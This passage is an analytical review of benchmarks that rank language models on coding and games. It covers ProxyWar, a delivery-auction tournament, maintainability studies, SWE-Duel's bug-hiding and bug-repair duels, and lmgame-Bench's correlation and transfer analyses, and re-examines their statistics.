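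Four of the nine games are single-player puzzles: Sudoku, a maze, 2048 and the Tower of Hanoi. Four are for two players: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and a version of Snake. The ninth is Texas Hold'em. Each model wrote five programs per game, one per tournament. TrueSkill ratings determine the ranks, and for the puzzles they come from comparing the programs' solo results.

The 18 models came out between September 2024 and June 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. In the table, a model's average rank is the mean of its published ranks in the nine games, where 1 is best.

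| Model | Tests passed by first program | Revisions per program | Average rank | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.4% | 0.18 | 5.2 | 31.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.3% | 0.07 | 6.8 | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 0.20 | 6.9 | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.6% | 0.31 | 7.4 | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.9% | 0.53 | 7.9 | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.1% | 0.29 | 8.1 | 34.5% |
| Codex Mini | 96.7% | 0.31 | 8.4 | 31.2% |
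| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 0.44 | 8.6 | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8% | 0.31 | 9.1 | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.9% | 0.22 | 10.0 | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.9% | 0.38 | 10.5 | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 | 84.4% | 0.91 | 10.9 | 27.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.8% | 0.62 | 11.1 | 21.5% |
| Magistral Small | 81.1% | 1.20 | 11.1 | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91.5% | 0.69 | 11.5 | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 85.8% | 0.98 | 12.2 | 13.4% |
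| Codestral | 89.0% | 0.60 | 12.2 | 31.1% |
| Mercury Coder | 89.0% | 0.67 | 14.2 | 18.7% |

### How far tests and tournaments agree

Peng and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.23 between the test score and the tournament ranking, and conclude that such test scores fail to predict performance in competition. One of their examples is o3-mini, which has the best test score but, they say, ranks in the middle of the tournament field. Their own tables put it second by both average rank and matches won.

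The correlation is also higher when recalculated from those tables, at 0.61 between test score and average rank and 0.45 between test score and share of matches won. With 18 models, 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. But the two tournament measures correlate with each other at only 0.72, so the test score agrees with average rank almost as well as the share of matches won does. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from DeepSeek R1, which is 15th on the tests and first in matches won. Without it, the correlation between test score and average rank rises to 0.74.

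The test score, Pass@1, is also more lenient than its definition. Peng and colleagues define it as the share of first programs that pass every test, but the published percentages match the share of individual tests passed, out of 365 results per model. Nearly a third of those tests check only the structure of the code, so a program with one fatal bug can still score well.

The number of revisions is a stricter measure, because a model whose first programs all work needs none. Models that needed fewer revisions did better in the tournaments, with a correlation of 0.82 between revisions and average rank. This may be partly because a program that never passed the tests missed its tournament and probably counted as last. But among the 11 models that entered at least 95% of their tournaments, the correlation is still 0.81, though the correlation between Pass@1 and average rank falls to 0.39. These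 groups are small, but the results suggest that writing code that works the first time is more closely linked to winning in ProxyWar than Peng and colleagues conclude.

That doesn't settle whether winners also do well on ordinary programming tasks, because ProxyWar runs its tests on the game programs themselves. DeepSeek R1 wins nearly three times as many matches as Qwen2.5 Coder. Peng and colleagues suggest that the two models may look alike on conventional benchmarks, but they give no benchmark scores for either.

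### Passing every test and losing

Some models with similar test scores still differ in how often they win. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same test score, and all their programs qualified for the tournaments, but DeepSeek V3 won 35.9% of its matches and Claude won 21.0%.

Sudoku shows how this can happen. DeepSeek R1 wrote a short program that takes the first empty square, tries each permitted digit and goes back when it gets stuck. GPT-4.1's program starts with the squares that have the fewest possible digits, and first tries the digits that restrict other squares least. In theory this leads to fewer dead ends, but the program was nearly 28 times slower than R1's. R1's average rank in Sudoku was 1.4, and GPT-4.1's was 14.8.

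Peng and colleagues blame the time the extra bookkeeping takes in Python. Another possible cause is that the code they print sorts the empty squares only once, at the start, although the number of possible digits changes with every digit placed. The usual version of this method recounts as it fills the grid, so GPT-4.1's program may do much of the extra work without most of the benefit. Either way, the problem is inefficient code rather than poor strategy against an opponent.

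A program can also fail because its strategy is weak. Danassis and Goel (2025), in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, had four models write programs that run a delivery company. In each match, two companies bid for 50 deliveries, one at a time. The lower bidder gets the delivery and is paid what it bid. Each company then plans routes for its two vehicles, and the one with the larger profit wins the match.

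The models corrected their programs until testing found no more bugs. Even so, 33 of the 40 programs finished below a simple one that estimates an average delivery cost and bids that amount every time. Programs that students wrote in 2020 took the top five places. The models were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so newer ones may do much better.

Another of the simple programs can lose even though its code works correctly. It calculates how much a delivery would add to its costs and bids roughly that amount. If the extra cost is €40, the program bids €40, wins, delivers the parcel on a valid route and makes no profit. A program that bid €50 would win fewer deliveries but earn €10 on each. Both would pass unit tests for vehicle capacity and completed deliveries. In the tournaments, the program that bid its costs won 45% of its matches, while the one with the fixed bid won 69%.

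Some of the models' losses also came from their planning algorithms, which are closer to ordinary programming than bidding is. In an earlier trial without auctions, where the programs only planned routes, their profits ranged from 19% above a simple template's to 194% below it.

### Winning with code that nobody could maintain

The reverse also happens, as Yang and colleagues found with the messy but winning codebases in CodeClash.

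Ordinary unit tests can miss this problem too. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of selected functions from real projects and had agents write them again. They kept the new versions that passed the original tests. An agent then had to fix a bug or add a feature, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the human originals. It succeeded less often with the agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Each combination was run only once per task, so some smaller gaps may be noise.

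Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors were better predictors. To reward maintainable code, a benchmark would therefore probably need to have a person or another agent build on that code. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites one such test, in which agents' code accumulated over 98 milestones and the pass rate fell from 80% to 38%.

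### A narrow and a broad definition

On a narrow definition, coding ability means writing code that does what a description requires, within any stated limits on time and memory. The delivery program that bids its costs and a messy program that wins both meet this standard. GPT-4.1's Sudoku solver does too, unless the task required it to be fast. A lost match is evidence of poor coding only if the program broke a requirement.

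Broadly defined, coding ability includes everything a software developer needs for the job, such as choosing a method that serves the user's goal and writing code that other people can change. By this definition, a program that wins but that nobody can maintain falls short. The delivery program is harder to judge because that depends on the user's request. If the user asked for a program that makes money, choosing how to bid was part of the job and the program did it badly, but if the user specified the bidding rule, the program did exactly what it should.

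A tournament result fits neither definition well, because it reflects strategy, which the narrow definition leaves out, and doesn't measure maintenance, which the broad one includes. Unit tests come closer to the narrow definition if they are sound, but SWE-bench's tests often aren't.

### SWE-Duel: hiding and finding bugs

*SWE-DUEL* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has agents compete on 15 open-source projects in Python, Java, Go, JavaScript and C or C++. In each turn, one agent (Red) sets a task and the other (Blue) tries to solve it.

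Red works in three separate sessions, with no memory from one to the next:

1. It adds a feature to the project and writes tests for it. The feature must pass these tests and the project's existing ones.
2. It hides a bug in the feature and writes secret tests that expose the bug. The secret tests must pass on the clean version and fail on the faulty one, while all the visible tests still pass.
3. A fresh copy of the same agent reviews the faulty version without seeing the secret tests. If it can't repair the bug, the software rejects the task.

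Blue then receives the feature as if an outside contributor had submitted it. The prompt asks for a review and doesn't mention a bug. Blue wins if its final version passes the existing tests, the feature tests and the secret tests. It can't win by deleting the feature, because the feature tests would fail.

One task was to add a setting to a Java tool that strips unsafe content from web pages. The setting was meant to allow the tags for lists of terms and definitions, which are `dl`, `dt` and `dd`. Red also allowed `td`, the tag for a table cell, which looks like a repeat of `dt`. None of the visible tests caught this, but the secret test did.

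A participant is a model with a harness, and most used mini-swe-agent, the harness from CodeClash. Ten participants each played one match against every other, for a total of 45 matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined later and played five. A match has 30 turns, because each side sets one task per project, and the side with more points wins. Minn and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the match results, counting a draw as half a win. On their scale, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning a match.

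| Participant | Rating | Tasks set, out of 15 | Won–drawn–lost | Red turns won | Blue turns won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex CLI) | +2.82 | 13 | 8–1–1 | 11.3% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (mini-swe-agent) | +2.46 | 15 | 8–0–2 | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (mini-swe-agent) | +2.13 | 13 | 5–3–1 | 10.4% | 97.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | +1.82 | 13 | 5–2–2 | 15.6% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.50 | 15 | 5–1–3 | 18.5% | 91.9% |
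| GLM-5.2 | +1.19 | 13 | 4–2–3 | 14.8% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | +0.49 | 15 | 3–2–4 | 13.3% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | −1.41 | 15 | 2–2–6 | 7.3% | 87.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | −2.60 | 7 | 1–2–7 | 6.7% | 79.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | −3.86 | 5 | 1–0–9 | 2.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.55 | 10 | 0–1–4 | 2.7% | 72.0% |

The uncertainty is too large to clearly separate any two neighbours in this ranking. The total also combines two skills, hiding bugs and repairing them. Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent is second because its bugs were the hardest to find, but it comes eighth of 11 in a separate ranking for repairing bugs. The repair ranking is more useful for choosing a model to review code, since few developers need a model that hides bugs.

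### What happens when a task is missing

Red gets five attempts at each task. If all five fail, Blue automatically receives the point. This happened in 281 of the 1,500 turns. MiniMax M3 set only 5 of its 15 tasks, so each of its opponents started the match with ten of these points.

Minn and colleagues count missing tasks because they regard setting a valid task as part of software skill. This rule greatly affects the ranking. When they left out the missing tasks, Nemotron 3 Ultra rose from ninth to third and MiniMax M3 from tenth to seventh. GPT-5.5 with mini-swe-agent moved up to first, and Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent dropped to fifth.

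Nemotron's rise is weak evidence of skill, because nine of its ten Red wins came from one task. In that task, the documentation and visible tests for a web-security setting contradicted each other. Eight of the nine losing reviewers looked at the faulty condition, and several treated it as a documentation mistake.

The ranking that excludes missing tasks also counts single turns instead of whole matches, and that change alone alters the top of the table. Counting every turn puts Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent first and GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI fourth. The three scoring methods each produce a different winner for the same tournament.

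### One model, different harnesses

Claude Opus 4.8 came second with mini-swe-agent and eighth with Anthropic's own Claude Code. It repaired bugs about equally well with both, winning 88.7% and 87.3% of its Blue turns respectively. But it was better at setting tasks with mini-swe-agent, winning 27.3% of its Red turns compared with 7.3% with Claude Code.

Each percentage comes from only 15 tasks, which were given to many opponents, so the effect of the harness may be weaker than it looks. When GLM-5.2 attempted every task in the tournament, it failed on four of the 15 from mini-swe-agent and one of the 15 from Claude Code. A difference of three tasks could easily be luck. The published rank intervals for the two participants, 1–6 and 7–9, don't overlap, but they come from resampling matches. When Minn and colleagues resampled tasks in the ranking by turns, the intervals widened to 1–8 and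 2–10, which do overlap.

A separate tournament tested the effect of the harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code each played against themselves using three harnesses. Across all three models, mini-swe-agent won 52% of the points, Codex CLI 50% and Claude Code 48%, which is far too close to rank them. DeepSeek had the largest gap, winning 62% with Codex CLI and 40% with Claude Code, but even those uncertainty ranges overlap. None of these models comes from a company that makes one of the harnesses, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.5 benefits from Codex CLI in particular.

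### Competition without games

Benchmarks such as Gert Labs combine games with competition between players, but the two need not go together.

| | No opponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | SWE-bench | SWE-Duel |
| Games | Sudoku in ProxyWar | Reversi in ProxyWar, CodeClash |

ProxyWar allows a rough test of how much opponents affect the ranking of models. Across its 18 models, average rank in the four puzzles has a correlation of 0.78 with average rank in the five games with opponents. The order is therefore fairly similar with and without opponents, though failures to produce a working program would lower a model's rank in both groups and could explain part of the correlation.

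SWE-Duel shows that competition can bring some of the advantages claimed for games to real software. Nobody writes the tasks in advance, so they can't be in earlier training data, and they can become harder as models improve. In one experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to solve tasks created by three versions of GLM. It failed on one of 12 from GLM-5.1, none of 13 from GLM-5.2 and six of 14 from GLM-5.3. Scores can still reach a ceiling, however, because Red has to be able to repair its own bug. Blue already won 85% of the turns in which there was a task to solve.

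Competition doesn't remove faulty tests either. Minn and colleagues checked 50 of the 158 turns that Blue lost only on the secret tests. In three, the test had rejected a valid repair, and two others were unclear. In *SWINGARENA* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), models compete on real software in a different way, with one submitting a patch and another writing tests for it.

SWE-Duel is closer to a developer's work than ProxyWar is, because Blue has to understand other people's code, in projects of up to about 511,000 lines. But like ProxyWar, it checks only whether the tests pass, so a clumsy repair counts as much as a clean one, and the benchmark still doesn't meet the broad definition.

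Comparing SWE-Duel's ranking with one from games would directly show how much the games matter, but the benchmarks have almost no models in common. SWE-Duel and ProxyWar share none. SWE-Duel and GENSTRAT share only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is among the top four of 12 models at card games in GENSTRAT and last of 11 at setting and repairing bugs in SWE-Duel. That difference would make sense if these are different skills, but one model with five SWE-Duel matches is too little evidence to establish that. Even with five shared models, only almost perfect agreement could be distinguished from chance, since two unrelated rankings of five have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time.

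## lmgame-Bench: what game scores go along with

ProxyWar compared tournament results with unit tests of the same game programs. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compared model rankings in six well-known video games with rankings from 20 other benchmarks, three of which test coding. The models play all six games directly and write no code, so the quality of their programs can't explain any resemblance between a game ranking and a coding ranking.

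### Six games and three kinds of help

| Game | What the player does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | pushes boxes onto targets without getting them stuck | boxes on targets before the first dead end |
| Tetris | places falling blocks to fill lines | 1 per block placed, 10 per line cleared |
| 2048 | slides numbered tiles so that equal ones merge | 10 × log₂(sum of all merged tiles) |
| Candy Crush | swaps sweets to line up matching ones | sweets cleared in 50 moves |
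| Super Mario Bros | runs and jumps through a level | distance covered before losing three lives |
| Ace Attorney | finds contradictions in court testimony | correct actions before five mistakes |

The 13 models date from September 2024 to May 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Each can play with or without a harness made of separate modules. The perception module turns the screen into text. In the four grid games, it reads the positions from the game's own software and lists them, for instance "Box at (2,3)". The memory module stores the latest positions and moves, and adds a short comment on what the last move achieved. The reasoning module lets the model think at length before it answers.

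These are some of the scores without and with the perception and memory modules:

| Player | Sokoban | Tetris | 2048 | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 → 8.0 | 31 → 42 | 128 → 128 | 106 → 647 | 8 → 16 |
| o1 | 0 → 2.3 | 13 → 35 | 128 → 129 | 90 → 159 | 3 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 → 4.3 | 12 → 23 | 121 → 117 | 177 → 416 | 8 → 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 13 → 16 | 114 → 113 | 126 → 484 | 3 → 7 |
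| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 15 → 14 | 70 → 107 | 59 → 147 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 → 0 | 12 → 10 | 45 → 106 | 32 → 129 | 0 → 0 |
| Random moves | 0 | 10 | 100 | 117 | 0 |

Without the modules, many models played no better than chance. The ten models that accept images averaged 92 in Candy Crush, below the 117 for random moves, and the modules raised their average to 309. In 2048, where every 10 points mean twice as much merging, random moves merged almost 50 times as much as Llama 4 Maverick did without the modules. A game of 2048 ends after ten turns in a row that leave the board unchanged, so a model that keeps repeating an impossible move stops early, while random moves soon include a possible one. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports such repetition especially in models without step-by-step reasoning.

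Hu and colleagues measured a model's distance from random play by subtracting the average random score from the model's score and dividing by the standard deviation of the random scores. Over four of the games, the average distance was 0.75 without the modules and 3.33 with them. Most models had three runs per game, but o1 and o3 had only one.

The perception and memory modules help in different games. In Sokoban, o4-mini scored 1.3 both on its own and with memory, but 5.3 with perception. In 2048, GPT-4o's score rose from 70 to 107 with memory but only to 73 with perception. Scores without the modules therefore largely measure whether a model can read a screenshot and notice that its last move did nothing. The modules also change how the models rank. In Tetris, GPT-4o scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro without them but far lower with them.

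The assisted scores have a weakness too, because o3 writes the memory module's comments for every model and also describes the screen in Super Mario Bros and Ace Attorney. An assisted score for Llama 4 Maverick therefore partly measures o3, which came first in most of the games.

Newer models' scores still depend on how the game is displayed. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the survival game Craftax with three kinds of display. The model earned 11.4% of the possible reward from a grid of text symbols, 3.7% from images and 0.3% from the game's original text descriptions. A richer memory didn't help every model. At high reasoning effort, the related GPT-5.6 Luna did better on average with a simple history of the game.

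### From rankings to skills

For the comparison with other benchmarks, Hu and colleagues used eight of the 13 models. They ranked the eight on each benchmark and in each game, then calculated a *Spearman correlation* for every pair of rankings. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of eight models differ only in that two neighbours have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/504, or 0.98.

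Sokoban scores correlated strongly with mathematics and coding benchmarks, and Candy Crush scores with coding benchmarks. Tetris and 2048 scores correlated most closely with puzzle tests, and Ace Attorney scores with a language test. Hu and colleagues left Super Mario Bros out of the correlation analysis because its scores vary so much. GPT-4.1, for instance, averaged 2,126 with a standard deviation of 1,778.

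The next step was a *low-rank factorisation*, which approximates the table of results by a product of two smaller tables:

M ≈ A × B

A contains each model's scores on a few hidden abilities, and B contains each benchmark's weights for those abilities. Hu and colleagues interpreted four of the abilities as language and knowledge, coding, puzzles, and physical reasoning. Sokoban drew on puzzles and physical reasoning, Tetris and 2048 on puzzles, Candy Crush on coding and puzzles, and Ace Attorney on language. The hidden abilities aren't unique, because for any invertible matrix T, AT and T⁻¹B have the same product as A and B. The same results can therefore yield different abilities with different names.

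Finally, a linear model predicted each model's rank in a game from its ranks in five categories of benchmark:

predicted game rank = offset + Σ (weight × rank in category)

No weight could be negative, since being worse at mathematics shouldn't improve a game result. In the table, r is the correlation between predicted and actual ranks.

| Game | Language | Physics | Vision | Mathematics | Coding | r |
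|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 0.93 |
| Tetris | 1.76 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 1.98 | 2.22 | 0.83 |
| 2048 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Ace Attorney | 3.39 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Super Mario Bros | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Candy Crush | 0.68 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 2.46 | 0.86 |

In *Lmgame Bench*, their conference slides on the benchmark, Hu, Huo and colleagues interpret these weights as linking Sokoban, Tetris and 2048 with mathematics and coding, Ace Attorney with language, and Super Mario Bros and Candy Crush with physics.

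### Too few models for five weights

The table doesn't support two of these readings. Coding has a weight of zero in 2048, and the predictions for 2048 and Super Mario Bros are so poor that the weights for both games mean very little.

The better fits are less impressive than they look, because each one has five weights and an offset fitted to only eight ranks. An ordinary fit of five random-noise predictors to eight models has an expected r² of 5/7, or an r of about 0.85. Ruling out negative weights roughly halves the expected r² if the predictors are unrelated, but r is still near 0.6.

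The weights also change with the choice of categories. Hu and colleagues ran a second version with knowledge and puzzles in place of language and physics:

| Game | Mathematics, first version | Mathematics, second version | Coding, first version | Coding, second version | Puzzles, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2.16 | 1.73 | 2.21 | 1.48 | 2.43 |
| Tetris | 1.98 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.46 | 6.56 |
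| 2048 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.96 |

Tetris scores seemed to correlate with mathematics and coding only when puzzles weren't among the predictors. The second version, which includes puzzles, also predicts scores on all three games better, with an r of 0.94 for Tetris and 0.73 for 2048. Sokoban scores are still linked to coding in that version, but more weakly.

Such shifts are typical when predictors are similar, and these are very similar. In the published ranks, LiveBench's mathematics section, the image-question test MMMU and Chatbot Arena's vision ranking put the eight models in the same order. Any game's ranking therefore correlates equally with all three, so the ranks alone can't show whether the game requires mathematical or visual skill. The model names above those ranks are evidently in the wrong order, since they would make o3 the worst model on ten benchmarks, but this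 doesn't affect the correlations between benchmarks.

Coding has the opposite problem, because its three benchmarks give conflicting results. BigCodeBench's correlation works out at −0.12 with Aider and −0.48 with LiveBench's coding section. Either the models' coding skills differ a great deal between these tests, or the BigCodeBench row contains an error. Either way, it isn't clear what a correlation between a game and coding means.

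Ace Attorney's link with language may partly reflect memorization. Across 11 models, those that reproduced fan transcripts of the game more closely also scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.77. Hu and colleagues then replaced the characters' names, paraphrased the story and told the models to reason from the evidence. Among six models, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62. They say the correlation disappeared, because 0.62 isn't statistically significant, but with only six models even a fairly strong correlation wouldn't be significant.

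### One ability behind two scores

Better weights still wouldn't show that a game tests coding, because strong models tend to be better at everything. In the invented example below, each score is a model's general ability plus an amount that applies to only one task.

| Model | General ability | Coding extra | Game extra | Coding score | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | +6 | −4 | 36 | 26 |
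| B | 40 | −3 | +8 | 37 | 48 |
| C | 50 | −6 | 0 | 44 | 50 |
| D | 60 | −3 | −8 | 57 | 52 |
| E | 70 | +6 | +4 | 76 | 74 |

The game requires no code, and the two extras are uncorrelated. But the models rank in the same order on both scores, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.875. If all five models had a general ability of 50, only the extras would differ, and the correlation between the scores would be 0.

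A *partial correlation* removes the shared part by calculation. With g for the game, c for coding and a for general ability, it is

(r_gc − r_ga × r_ca) / √((1 − r_ga²)(1 − r_ca²))

In the example, general ability has a correlation of 0.928 with the game score and 0.942 with the coding score. The product of these correlations is 0.875, which equals the correlation between the two scores, so their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is 0.

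An obvious difference of this kind among the eight models in lmgame-Bench is that five reason step by step and three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick) do not. With the modules on, those three take the last three places in every game except Super Mario Bros. On 17 of the 20 other benchmarks, the same three models also come last each time, presumably these three. Two of the three exceptions are coding benchmarks.

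This split alone produces high correlations. If two rankings of eight models agree on the top five and bottom three but order the models at random within each group, their Spearman correlation averages 0.71. By the usual test, a correlation between eight ranks is significant from about 0.74, so only a little more agreement makes a game seem to have a special link with coding. The split also makes scores on very different games correlate. In the assisted scores, Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama, and Tetris, a falling-block puzzle, have a correlation of 0.91.

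### How much benchmarks share

The same overlap appears in much larger collections of scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between benchmarks with at least five models in common and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. A correlation of about 0.7 between a game and a coding test is therefore what one would expect if the two had no special connection.

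The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this overlap to describe each model by a single number. According to Epoch AI's methodology page, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The formula has no separate term for coding, mathematics or games.

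A related method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this first component captures about half the variance. BALROG, the suite of directly played games, has a weight of 0.27 in it, compared with 0.29 for the coding test Aider and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. So a game benchmark that involves no programming follows the general trend about as closely as coding benchmarks do.

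Other studies put the shared part higher. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance, and detects up to two more factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

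The range of models tested affects these figures. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart rank similarly on almost any test, which raises correlations. Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four from late 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but one would expect a fall when models of similar general ability differ mainly in their specialities.

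A common factor also doesn't have to come from a single ability. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from the claim that one underlying capacity causes it, a distinction psychologists have long debated for human intelligence. Epoch AI describes two explanations that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability drives all the scores. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

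Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, barely significant component. Claude models scored high on it because they did well at office and computer tasks but less well at advanced mathematics. The Factorio Learning Environment, a factory-building game in which models act by writing programs, is one of the benchmarks with a large weight on this component. Playing a game by writing code may therefore reflect a more specific skill than playing directly, as models do in BALROG, though one benchmark can't establish that.

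Some game scores correlate much less with other tests. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 with the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with a p-value of 0.09. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) compares a set of eight text games with nine benchmarks and finds no correlation above 0.66. In *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), a benchmark modelled on the TV series *Squid Game* correlates at only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena, and weakly with LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. The last two papers conclude that their games measure something other benchmarks don't.

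Noise could also explain part of this. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two tests, meaning the share of each one's variance that isn't chance, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

If a game has a reliability of 0.5 and a coding test has a reliability of 0.9, their scores would correlate at 0.67 even if they measured exactly the same ability. A low correlation is therefore evidence of a separate skill only if the game ranks the models in much the same order when researchers rerun it.

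Partial correlations that control for general ability could show whether a game has its own link with coding, but they need many more models than lmgame-Bench tested. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 86 models. The measure of general ability would also have to exclude both the game and the coding test, because otherwise controlling for it would remove part of the link being tested.

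### What practice at a game improves

Correlations can't show whether training on a game improves a model's coding, because strong models may do well at both for other reasons. If researchers train a model on a game and its coding improves, the training caused the improvement.

Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Sokoban with a single box on a 6×6 board, and another on Tetris with two kinds of block on a 4×4 board. They then tested both copies on other tasks. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to restack three blocks, and in WebShop it looks for a product in a simulated online shop. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. In BIRD, the only coding test, the model writes a database query to answer a question posed in plain English. The figures are success rates in percent.

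| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld in plain English | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld as a picture in text | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

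The clearest gain is in the picture version of Blocksworld, where the Sokoban-trained model solved 46 of 156 problems, up from 14. But it did not improve on the same kind of problem in plain English, so it may have learned to read symbols on a grid more than to plan. That explanation is less certain because one Sokoban-trained version also improved on the English problems, from 34.0% to 44.9%, when prompts asked for an answer without written reasoning.

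The WebShop gain depends heavily on the prompt. The figures in the table come from prompts that require written reasoning before each action. When the prompt didn't require reasoning, the untrained model succeeded 37.9% of the time, about twice as often as the Sokoban-trained model did when reasoning was required. Training then added only 4 to 6 points. With 256 test tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points, so the gain could be chance. In their slides, Hu and colleagues consider whether the model had just learned the format, and they conclude that it hadn't. They point to the picture version of Blocksworld, where the trained model scored 29.5% and the untrained one scored 9.0% and 12.8% under the two prompts. This is good evidence for Blocksworld, but it doesn't show that the WebShop gain came from more than learning the format.

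Training on the games didn't improve coding. The BIRD score fell by 7.5 points after training on Sokoban and by 5.2 after Tetris, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the first drop may be real and the second may be chance. GSM8K didn't improve either, but the model already solved 89.5% of the problems and had little room to. Training on GSM8K brought little or no improvement in Sokoban. Across models, Sokoban scores correlate with mathematics and coding scores, even though training this model on one skill didn't clearly improve another. A shared cause, such as more computing power or better general training, would produce that pattern.

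The abstract of the published version, *lmgame-Bench* (2026), keeps the claim that games align with core abilities but no longer mentions transfer from training.

Training on more kinds of games may transfer better to other tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 tasks from many kinds of game. It then solved 63.5% of the problems in Reasoning Gym, a separate collection of reasoning tasks, and beat versions of the same model trained on mathematics or code. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), training on Snake and a rotation puzzle improved a model's answers to mathematics questions with images. However, these are gains in reasoning, and the models practised choosing moves rather than writing programs to choose them. A gain can also look larger than it is if the starting score is too low. Hu and colleagues point out that SPIRAL, another study of training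 on games, reports much lower mathematics scores for the untrained DeepSeek model than DeepSeek published.

A game score can indicate other abilities even if training on the game doesn't improve them. Similarly, a vocabulary test can predict how well people read, even though memorizing its word list would hardly improve their reading. But once people memorize the list, the test no longer predicts much. The same problem arises with the Sokoban-trained model. Its Sokoban score more than doubled while its score for writing database queries fell, so anyone judging its coding ability by the game would have wrongly concluded that it had improved.
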